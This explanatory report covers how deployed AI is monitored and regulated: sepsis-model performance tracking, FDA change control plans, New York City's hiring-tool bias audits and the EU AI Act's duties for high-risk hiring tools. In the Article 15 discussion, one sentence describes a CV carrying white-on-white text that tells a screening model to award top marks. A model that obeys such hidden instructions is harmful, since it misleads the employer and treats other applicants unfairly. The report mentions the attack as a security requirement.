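To monitor a prediction model, a hospital needs to log the time of each score, the model version, the inputs (including missing ones), the threshold, and whether an alert appeared or was silenced. It also needs to record who saw the alert and when doctors ordered tests and treatment. The hospital needs the version to connect a decline in performance to an update, and the order times to tell whether the model flagged a patient before doctors acted. At Mass General Brigham, a sepsis model's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when researchers counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

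The hospital next needs to find out what happened to the patients. It should choose one definition of sepsis and keep it, because changing the definition can look like a change in the model. An automatic search of the records takes little work, but a search based on Sepsis-3 finds only patients whom doctors tested and treated. Clinicians therefore also need to read a random sample of records. The sample should include patients whom the model did not flag, because reviewing only the alerts shows how many were false but not how many cases the model missed. In the 2021 study, about 5% of unflagged stays involved sepsis, so a review of 100 such records would have found about five missed cases.

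Some warning signs appear before the outcomes are known. Staff can check every day whether a laboratory feed has stopped, whether the average score has moved, and how many patients the model flags. These changes help staff decide what to investigate, but they do not prove that accuracy has fallen, since a bad flu season can also raise the number of alerts. Sensitivity and the share of correct alerts take longer to measure.

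Finally, the hospital should decide in advance how large a decline will trigger a review, who will lead it, and who has the authority to change the threshold, retrain the model or switch it off. It also needs a fallback, such as regular screening by nurses. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### How many cases it takes to detect a decline

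Suppose that a hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false signal when nothing has changed (the significance level), and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power). The number of true sepsis cases it needs in each of the two periods it compares is:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 294

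The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.842 comes from the power, and 0.75 is the average of the two sensitivities. If 7% of patients have sepsis, 294 cases require about 4,200 admissions in each period.

Michigan Medicine had about 4,200 admissions every five weeks in 2019. A small hospital with that many admissions a year would need a full year of data before the change and another year after it. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would require far more data, about 1,094 cases or 15,600 admissions in each period.

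A hospital with a long record of the model's earlier performance needs fewer new cases. If it already knows that the sensitivity was 80%, it needs only about 137 new cases, or about 1,960 admissions. Small hospitals could also pool their results. Ten hospitals with 4,200 admissions a year each would together reach 294 cases in about five weeks, but the combined figure could hide a failure at one of them.

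Frequent checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false signal in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Statistical methods for repeated checks include the cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations until the total passes a limit. Ansari and colleagues note that one such method for prediction models becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, because treatment then hides more of the outcomes patients would have had without it.

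Dutta and colleagues plotted weekly accuracy and found no decline over the study period. Even their nine-hospital system had only about 243 cases of Sepsis-3 a week, so a weekly chart would show a sudden collapse more clearly than a gradual decline. The model and its settings did not change during the study, so the result does not show how an update would affect accuracy.

### What practitioners find difficult

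The NIST report by Rao and colleagues collects the difficulties people face in monitoring deployed AI of all kinds. In April and May 2025, NIST held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the comments and excerpts by theme into six categories of monitoring. The table applies these categories to a sepsis model.

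| Category | NIST's question | For a sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Has its sensitivity fallen? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do new scores arrive every 15 minutes? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do nurses understand the alerts or dismiss them? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Could someone tamper with the inputs? |
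| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Does each use of the scores fit the law and hospital policy? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | How do alerts at hundreds of hospitals affect antibiotic use and deaths? |

The evaluations of Epic's model mostly belong to the first category. Human factors came up more often, relative to other subjects, in workshop discussions than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers have neglected them. This neglect matters for sepsis alerts because an accurate alert doesn't help a patient if the nurse has learned to ignore it.

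The pace of change was one of the main barriers. Participants said it was difficult to check new vendor features before they go into use, and one paper in the review warns that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. The sample sizes above make this a serious problem for a small hospital. If it needs a year of data to detect a decline in performance, the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

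Limited resources were another barrier. Monitoring takes money, computing power and staff who understand AI, and participants found such staff hard to hire. Without them, an organisation may track the wrong measures and become overconfident. Administrative work adds delay. One participant said an organisation can take months to approve even studies exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

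Other barriers arise in daily work. Outcome data are often late, expensive or nonexistent, though hospitals are better placed than many organisations because they usually learn within days whether a patient has sepsis. Logs can expose private information, and pop-up surveys tend to attract answers only from unhappy users. Participants also said it was often unclear what to do once monitoring had detected a problem, which is a reason to assign responsibility for that decision in advance.

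The report lists what experts find difficult. It does not test any monitoring method or measure how common each problem is. It focuses on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider the ideas relevant to other kinds of AI.

### Approving updates in advance

US law excludes some software from its definition of a medical device, and hospitals use the Epic sepsis model without authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Epic could therefore change the type of model, and hospitals can retrain the model, without applying to the FDA. Singh called for more regulatory oversight of such tools after the 2021 study. The rest of this section applies only to software that the FDA reviews as a device.

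The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Manufacturers generally must file a new submission when a change needs review. This suits a metal implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2019 the agency therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get approval for specified future changes when it first applies to sell the device.

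The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding and covers the FDA's three main device review routes.

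One of the FDA's six example scenarios concerns software for skin lesions. An imaginary product of this kind, which helps dermatologists decide which lesions to remove for testing, might have the following plan:

1. The company will retrain the model on new photographs to reduce false alarms, and will add support for two more cameras of a stated quality.
2. It will keep the test photographs separate from the training data. A new version must detect at least 90% of cancers, raise fewer false alarms than the old one, and meet the same standard for lighter and darker skin. The company will tell users about each update and be ready to restore the previous version.
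3. The main benefit is fewer unnecessary procedures. The main risk is that a better average hides worse results for some patients, which the separate tests by skin tone should reveal.

The company can release the retrained model without another submission if it passes, but the plan does not permit release if the model misses too many cancers.

Such a plan depends on how precisely its tests measure performance. If the test set contains 100 cancers and the new version finds 90, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The plan also depends on which earlier version each update is compared with. If each version could be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower detection by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA first authorised would prevent this.

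The plan covers only the changes it specifies, and the manufacturer has to make them as agreed. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers, explain in a summary of the final guidance that departures from the plan and changes outside its scope still need a new submission. For example, the imaginary company could not use its plan to sell the software to patients at home or to add a diagnosis that the plan does not mention. A plan also cannot prevent changes outside the device that make it less accurate, such as a shift towards older patients.

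Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who studied their use, call this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). One possible reason is that a manufacturer has to know its next changes before the product goes on sale. A plan works well for regular retraining but is little help to a company that expects to replace the whole model with a new type.

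Advance approval also does not settle how to measure the device's performance in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), its latest position on the subject, the FDA says that manufacturers evaluate many AI-enabled devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. It calls these methods useful for a baseline but "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks companies and hospitals which measures they use, where they get the data, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how users' behaviour affects performance over time.

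In its request for comments, which closed on 1 December 2025, the FDA asked in particular for methods that hospitals and clinics already use at scale and that are supported by evidence from real use. The FDA wrote that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. European law, by contrast, already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale.

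## Hiring tools under a mandatory audit: New York City's Local Law 144

Employers use software to screen résumés, rank applicants and score them for qualities such as "culture fit". Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent audit of many of these tools. The law prescribes one calculation and makes employers publish the result, whereas a hospital that monitors a sepsis model has to decide for itself what to measure.

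### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote its detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers machine-learning and similar tools that produce a score, category, recommendation or ranking, but only if the employer does one of three things with the output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
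- uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

Suppose an employer shortlists applicants using a software score, a writing test and a recruiter's rating. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but it generally does not apply if the score counts for 30% and the recruiter's rating for 40%, even though applicants face the same software. Coverage therefore depends on the operational context, and outsiders rarely know how an employer weighs its criteria.

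The law applies to screening at any stage as well as to final decisions, for jobs connected to an office in the city. An employer with a covered tool has three main duties:

1. An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year.
2. The employer must post a summary on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group.
3. It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer need not offer one.

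Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor's main task is to calculate the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In DCWP's example, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants.

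US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a ratio of 0.4, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Ratios for small groups are unstable. DCWP's example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool advances seven, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may therefore leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but the audit may then miss a problem affecting the smallest groups.

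### Whose data the auditor uses

An audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. The records may come from several employers. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. DCWP sets no minimum for the employer's share of the data, and the employers don't have to have been hiring for the same kind of job.

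Pooling can hide discrimination completely. Suppose that two employers use the same tool.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50 | Women |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.50 | Men |
| Pooled | 70 of 200 (35%) | 145 of 400 (36.25%) | 0.97 | Men |

Employer A selects women at half the rate of men and the other employer does the reverse, so the differences almost cancel out in the pooled audit. Both employers could post that audit. A woman applying to employer A would then read that the tool slightly favours women, although her chance of selection there is half that of a man.

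Pooling employers' data can also create a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects half of its 300 male and 100 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 100 male and 300 female applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate. Together they select 160 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women, for an impact ratio of 0.50, because most of the women applied to the employer that selects fewer people.

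If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data not from real use. DCWP does not define "statistically significant" or specify what the test data must look like. The summary only has to include the source of the test data.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, while the rest did not make the source clear. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their results provided no evidence about whether the tool was biased.

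The scoring rule is also a problem because employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's, but an audit that follows the rules would not show this disparity.

Many applicants also decline to state their sex or race. DCWP's example leaves out 250 people for this reason and gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, which is an extreme assumption, the true ratio would be 0.51. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked such information for some applicants. On the worst assumption, 70% of the published ratios they could test might be below 0.8. That share falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same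 mix of backgrounds as the others.

### Few published audits

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, and the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

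An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit needed one, so these numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They list seven possible explanations for it, and the employer's legal position depends on which one applies.

| Why an investigator might find nothing | Has the employer complied? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | Yes |
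| It has judged that its tool is outside the law | Yes, if the judgement is correct |
| It sends notices by email or post | Yes for the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It does not know about the law | No, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | No, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | No, if it uses a covered tool |
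| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Doubtful, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, since the definition of a covered tool is narrow. Another employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York in order to comply.

Interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in *Auditing Work*, by Groves and colleagues (2024), provide better evidence of real non-compliance. Wright and colleagues report from that study that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then refused to post it. Employers have a reason to refuse, because one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

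Selective publication would also explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were below 0.8, when auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These results are closer than they seem, because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would still contain at least one that low.

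The number of published audits stayed small. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. They found 2024 successors for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

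Although a potential problem is not a proven violation, this is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the small number of posted audits, because both teams examined the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Interviews and demonstrations could help DCWP determine whether the law covers a tool, which it cannot tell from an employer's website.

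The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money and staff under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. But law firms that sell compliance advice have an interest in warning of tougher enforcement, and the department may have priorities other than hiring tools. A penalty under Local Law 144 would be a better sign of change. Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they published in June 2025.

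### The case for a narrow measure

An auditor can calculate the impact ratio from only the counts of applicants and selections, and can repeat the calculation every year. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that automates the required tests. A fixed formula also prevents each employer from choosing whichever fairness measure makes its tool look best, a danger because such measures can conflict, as they did in Amsterdam.

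An audit requirement is also easier to enforce than a general duty to be fair. An inspector can check whether an audit exists, whether it is less than a year old and whether the arithmetic is right. For example, no ratio should exceed 1 if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to use for comparison. This makes the audits harder to compare, but DCWP could find and correct such mistakes with little effort.

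Outsiders discovered the random test data and the missing applicants from the resulting public record, even though it was incomplete. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had also led clients to document their systems and discuss wider risks. One called the law "the first pancake", meaning that a first attempt always comes out badly but makes later ones better.

The definition of a covered tool has weakened enforcement more than the formula has. In public comments on the rules, civil society groups asked the city to drop the test of how heavily an employer relies on the output, but the city kept it, as industry groups wanted. If the law kept the same formula but covered every tool used to score applicants, it would be easier to enforce, because an inspector would only have to establish that the employer used one.

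Even a perfectly enforced audit would leave out much of what matters to applicants, including whether the tool selects people who can do the job. A useless program that picks applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample. A low ratio might come from testing a skill that the job really requires, so it should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic ban.

The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability or age. A video interview may still disadvantage someone with a speech impairment, for instance. Disability would be hard to audit in the same way because applicants may not want to disclose it. An evaluator could instead test the tool with disabled volunteers and check how the employer handles requests for adjustments. European law relies more on broader duties that cover the process around a tool.

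An audit of scores also does not measure what recruiters do with them. Recruiters may follow the ranking for everyone, or overrule it more often for applicants who resemble them. Local Law 144 does not require audits to report how often recruiters overrule the ranking. Gerchick and colleagues could not even identify the type of job in 62% of the audits.

The audit result may also be out of date before the year ends. The law requires an audit only once a year, so an employer can start hiring for different jobs or change its cut-off in the meantime and keep the same audit on its website. Some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

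### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under DCWP's rules, an auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. DCWP does not approve auditors, so strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones.

Auditors also have little power to obtain data. The law places duties only on employers, while vendors often hold the records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split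 between men and women, although the rules forbid invented demographic data.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a stricter system. An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Several of their proposals address weaknesses in New York's audits:

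| Weakness in New York | Proposal |
|---|---|
| A pooled audit can stand in for an employer's own results | Each finding applies only to a stated version, use, group of users and setting |
| Vendors can withhold data | Developers must share information about the system, and deployers must share records of its use |
| An auditor can choose favourable data | The evaluator records its questions and methods before testing begins |
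| Employers choose and pay their auditors | A separate fund collects fees from companies, then assigns and pays the evaluators |
| Some auditors also sell advice | Evaluators may not sell advisory services to companies they assess |
| Nobody routinely checks the auditors | An oversight body licenses evaluators and reviews samples of their work |

They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result. This would matter in New York, where one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. A company has less to gain from withholding data if it knows this will lead to a public finding of insufficient evidence.

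The case for separating payment for an evaluation from the choice of evaluator is strong. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present market to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to another agency if the first refused a top rating. But the full proposal would be expensive because it needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitration authority and organisations to certify evaluators and validate their methods, most of which do not exist. The paper also proposes a design without testing it. Schwartz and Waters, who proposed the FRAME testing service, co-wrote the paper and have an interest in more demand for evaluation.

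California has adopted a small part of this. A law passed in September 2026 lets organisations apply for official verifier status but does not require anyone to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration would make bad auditors easier to trace, but it would not give auditors access to a vendor's data.

New York could correct some of the worst faults without new institutions. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a public repository and that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and explain how they combined the data. The city could also require each employer to publish its own counts beside the pooled ones. A small employer's ratios would be noisy, but applicants to employer A would see that it selected 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women.

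## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act and its technical standards

The EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers hiring tools more broadly than New York's law, which covers only some of them and prescribes one calculation. The Act places duties on both the company that sells a tool and the employer that uses it, and many of these duties depend on the setting where the tool is used. It states the duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. Most of these standards are late, so the EU has postponed the duties. Those for hiring tools now begin on 2 December 2027.

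### One hiring tool and two responsible organisations

The Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict duties for uses it classes as high-risk, and places few duties or none on the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk. If an Irish company sells a tool that scores applicants' CVs from 0 to 100, and a public hospital group in Spain uses it to shortlist nurses, the company is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer.

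Some tools on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. Scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling, so the hospital group can't exempt its tool by treating the score as a minor factor, although an employer can do this under New York's law.

For several duties, the organisation that has to act is not the one that knows the setting best.

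| Step | Who must act | Who knows the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Provider | Provider for the purpose, deployer for the misuse |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Both, in part |
| Suitable data (Article 10) | Provider | Deployer, which holds past applications |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Provider | Provider for test results, deployer for results in use |
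| Instructions, oversight and logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Deployer |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | Deployer |
| Testing in real conditions (Article 60) | Provider, with the deployer's agreement | Deployer |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Mostly the deployer |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Deployer or the applicant |
| Reassessment after a substantial modification | Provider, or whoever makes the change | Whoever makes the change |

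### Before the tool goes on sale

The provider starts by stating the intended purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, repeats the Act's definition, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use". Both the provider's instructions and its advertising count. If the Irish company's manual limits the tool to office jobs in Ireland but its website offers it for any job in Europe, the company has widened the purpose and must provide evidence for more uses. Like a car's operational design domain, a narrow purpose limits the conditions the system is meant for, but no software stops the hospital from going outside those limits by uploading nurses' CVs.

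The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour. A recruiter with 300 applications might reject everyone who scores below 50 without opening their CVs. The provider can guess that this will happen somewhere, but the hospital group knows how many applications each recruiter has to handle.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the tool's whole life. Suppose the model has learned to give lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment, which would disadvantage parents returning to work. The company should first try to remove the fault from the design, perhaps by retraining the model to ignore gaps. If risk remains, it can add a safeguard, such as a second reading of low-scoring CVs with gaps, and warn and train recruiters. It continues reducing the risk until it judges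 what remains acceptable. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so the company does not have to solve the hospital's staff shortage.

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as that purpose requires. Applications for office jobs in Ireland would not be enough to support a tool for hiring nurses in Spain, whose applications show different qualifications and careers. The company building the tool would need records from hospitals, which may be unwilling or legally unable to share them.

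The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to make checks for bias somewhat easier. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias when no other data would do. Deployers may now do so too, under the same safeguards. But applicants may still be unwilling to disclose such data, and the change does not require deployers to look for bias.

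Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness at a level appropriate to the purpose, and the provider must declare the accuracy in its instructions. The Act gives no figure and does not define what accuracy means in CV screening, where the easiest measure is agreement with recruiters' past decisions. A tool could score well by copying their prejudices. Robustness covers problems such as a poorly scanned CV. The article's security requirement covers deliberate manipulation, such as white text on a white page that tells the model to give the applicant top marks.

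The provider of a hiring tool then assesses its own compliance, so nobody independent has to check the tool before it goes on sale. New York at least requires an outside auditor. Of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to Regulation 2026/1744.

### What the employer has to do

Article 26 requires the hospital group to follow the instructions and to assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The group must use input data that suit the tool's purpose, keep the tool's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If the group has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities.

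These duties cover much of what New York's audits leave out, but they are hard to measure. The Act does not specify how much time a recruiter needs to review a score, and a hospital could give its recruiters full authority to overrule the tool without giving them any time to do so.

Article 27 comes closest to requiring an assessment of operational context. Before first using the tool, the deployer must describe the process the tool will be part of, how long and how often staff will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The Spanish hospital group would have to write this assessment, but a hotel chain using the same tool for receptionists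 would not. In similar cases, a deployer may reuse an earlier assessment, even one by the provider. This saves work, but the result can be as general as the description Article 27 was supposed to replace.

An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, and the developer does not offer the chatbot for that purpose, the employer has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. A small firm that pastes CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to know that it has these duties, and it would have no access to the training data that Article 10 covers.

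### Trials on real applicants

Article 60 allows a provider to test an unfinished tool on real applicants for up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. The provider needs a test plan, approval from the national authority, the deployer's agreement and qualified people to oversee the trial. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's recommendations. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw without giving a reason, though the Act makes an exception for some law enforcement tests.

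People who applied for welfare during Amsterdam's live pilot could not choose whether to take part. Requiring consent could make a trial's results misleading, because applicants who agree may differ from those who refuse. Applicants may also feel pressure to agree when the person asking is a possible employer.

Regulation 2026/1744 extended testing in real-world conditions to AI in regulated products, so more companies could use it. The regulation also postponed the duties that these tests help companies meet.

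### After the tool enters use

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the official text as amended, says that deployers "may" supply these data. The Irish company can see the scores its tool produces, but only the hospitals know whom they interviewed, whom they hired and whether those people were good nurses. Without a contract to share this information, the company could monitor little more than whether its software is running. Hospitals that monitor sepsis models have an easier task because they hold both the predictions and the outcomes.

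The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. Regulation 2026/1744 replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. The change saves providers some paperwork, but a hospital group with five suppliers may receive five different requests for data, and regulators will find it harder to compare the data these requests produce.

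Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the CV tool could count. However, someone would have to compare many decisions to detect it, because a rejected nurse sees only the rejection and the hospital sees only one more low score.

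A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it changes the tool's intended purpose, or if it affects the tool's compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. If the company described quarterly retraining in its first assessment, it can retrain within the limits it described, much as a medical device maker can under a change plan agreed with the FDA. If it adds a feature that scores video interviews, it has to assess the tool again. It is less clear whether replacing the underlying language model is a substantial modification, and the provider makes the first judgement.

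Changes in the tool's environment do not trigger a new assessment. If most applicants begin to write their CVs with AI, the scores may stop distinguishing good candidates from weak ones, even though the company has not changed the tool. Only risk management and monitoring can catch this, and both rely on hospitals reporting what they see to the company.

### How a standard turns a duty into checks

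*Making digital regulation work* (2025) calls the Act's requirements "deliberately abstract", and companies find them hard to apply without standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the procedure. The Commission requests a standard, and a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafts it. After the standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if it reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that the provider does not comply. Providers may comply in other ways, but without this presumption.

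The draft on risk management breaks Article 9 into steps that leave a record. An assessor who applied it to the CV tool could ask to see:

1. a statement of the intended purpose and a list of foreseeable misuses
2. the company's criteria for acceptable risk and the evidence behind them
3. the hazards, with the chain of events that leads from each to a harm, and an estimate of probability and severity
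4. a test plan and the results, including any tests in real conditions
5. evidence that each safeguard works, and a judgement on the risk that remains overall
6. a plan for collecting and reviewing information after the sale

An assessor can easily see when the file omits a step, such as considering recruiters who reject applicants on the score alone, and can ask why. Checking whether the estimates are right is much harder. The company might describe such misuse as "rare" because it has never observed recruiters during a busy month such as January.

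### Standards for organisations, tests of products and NIST's framework

Companies often advertise compliance with an AI standard without saying whether someone examined their management or their product.

| Document | What it covers | Legal effect under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI in general | None by itself |
| EN 18286 | The quality management system of a provider of AI systems | Presumption of conformity for the quality system |
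| ISO/IEC 4213 (new version in development) | How to measure performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation | None by itself |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on managing AI risk | None |

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibility and improve its handling of AI. Outside bodies can certify compliance. The Commission says that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a European standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the resulting standard, which covers how a provider governs, documents and controls its AI systems throughout their lives.

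A quality system helps a company do its work, including testing, properly and consistently, but it does not set the score that a particular CV tool should reach. The Irish company could have an excellent system for approving new versions and still sell a tool that ranks nurses badly, because the company chose the wrong measure of a good nurse. A product test could reveal the poor ranking, but a test of one version is weak evidence of whether the company will test the next version as carefully.

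NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of any kind. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. In the "map" function, an organisation describes the system's intended use, its users and the people it affects before choosing what to measure. Organisations can also write a profile that adapts the framework to one setting, and NIST gives hiring as an example. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. This makes it flexible and easy to adopt, but a rejected job applicant can learn almost nothing from an employer's claim to follow it.

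### Late standards and later duties

The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, to be delivered by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). In October 2025 they adopted an emergency measure that allows a draft to skip the formal vote if its public enquiry, the consultation stage, goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to work with a first version whose faults are already known.

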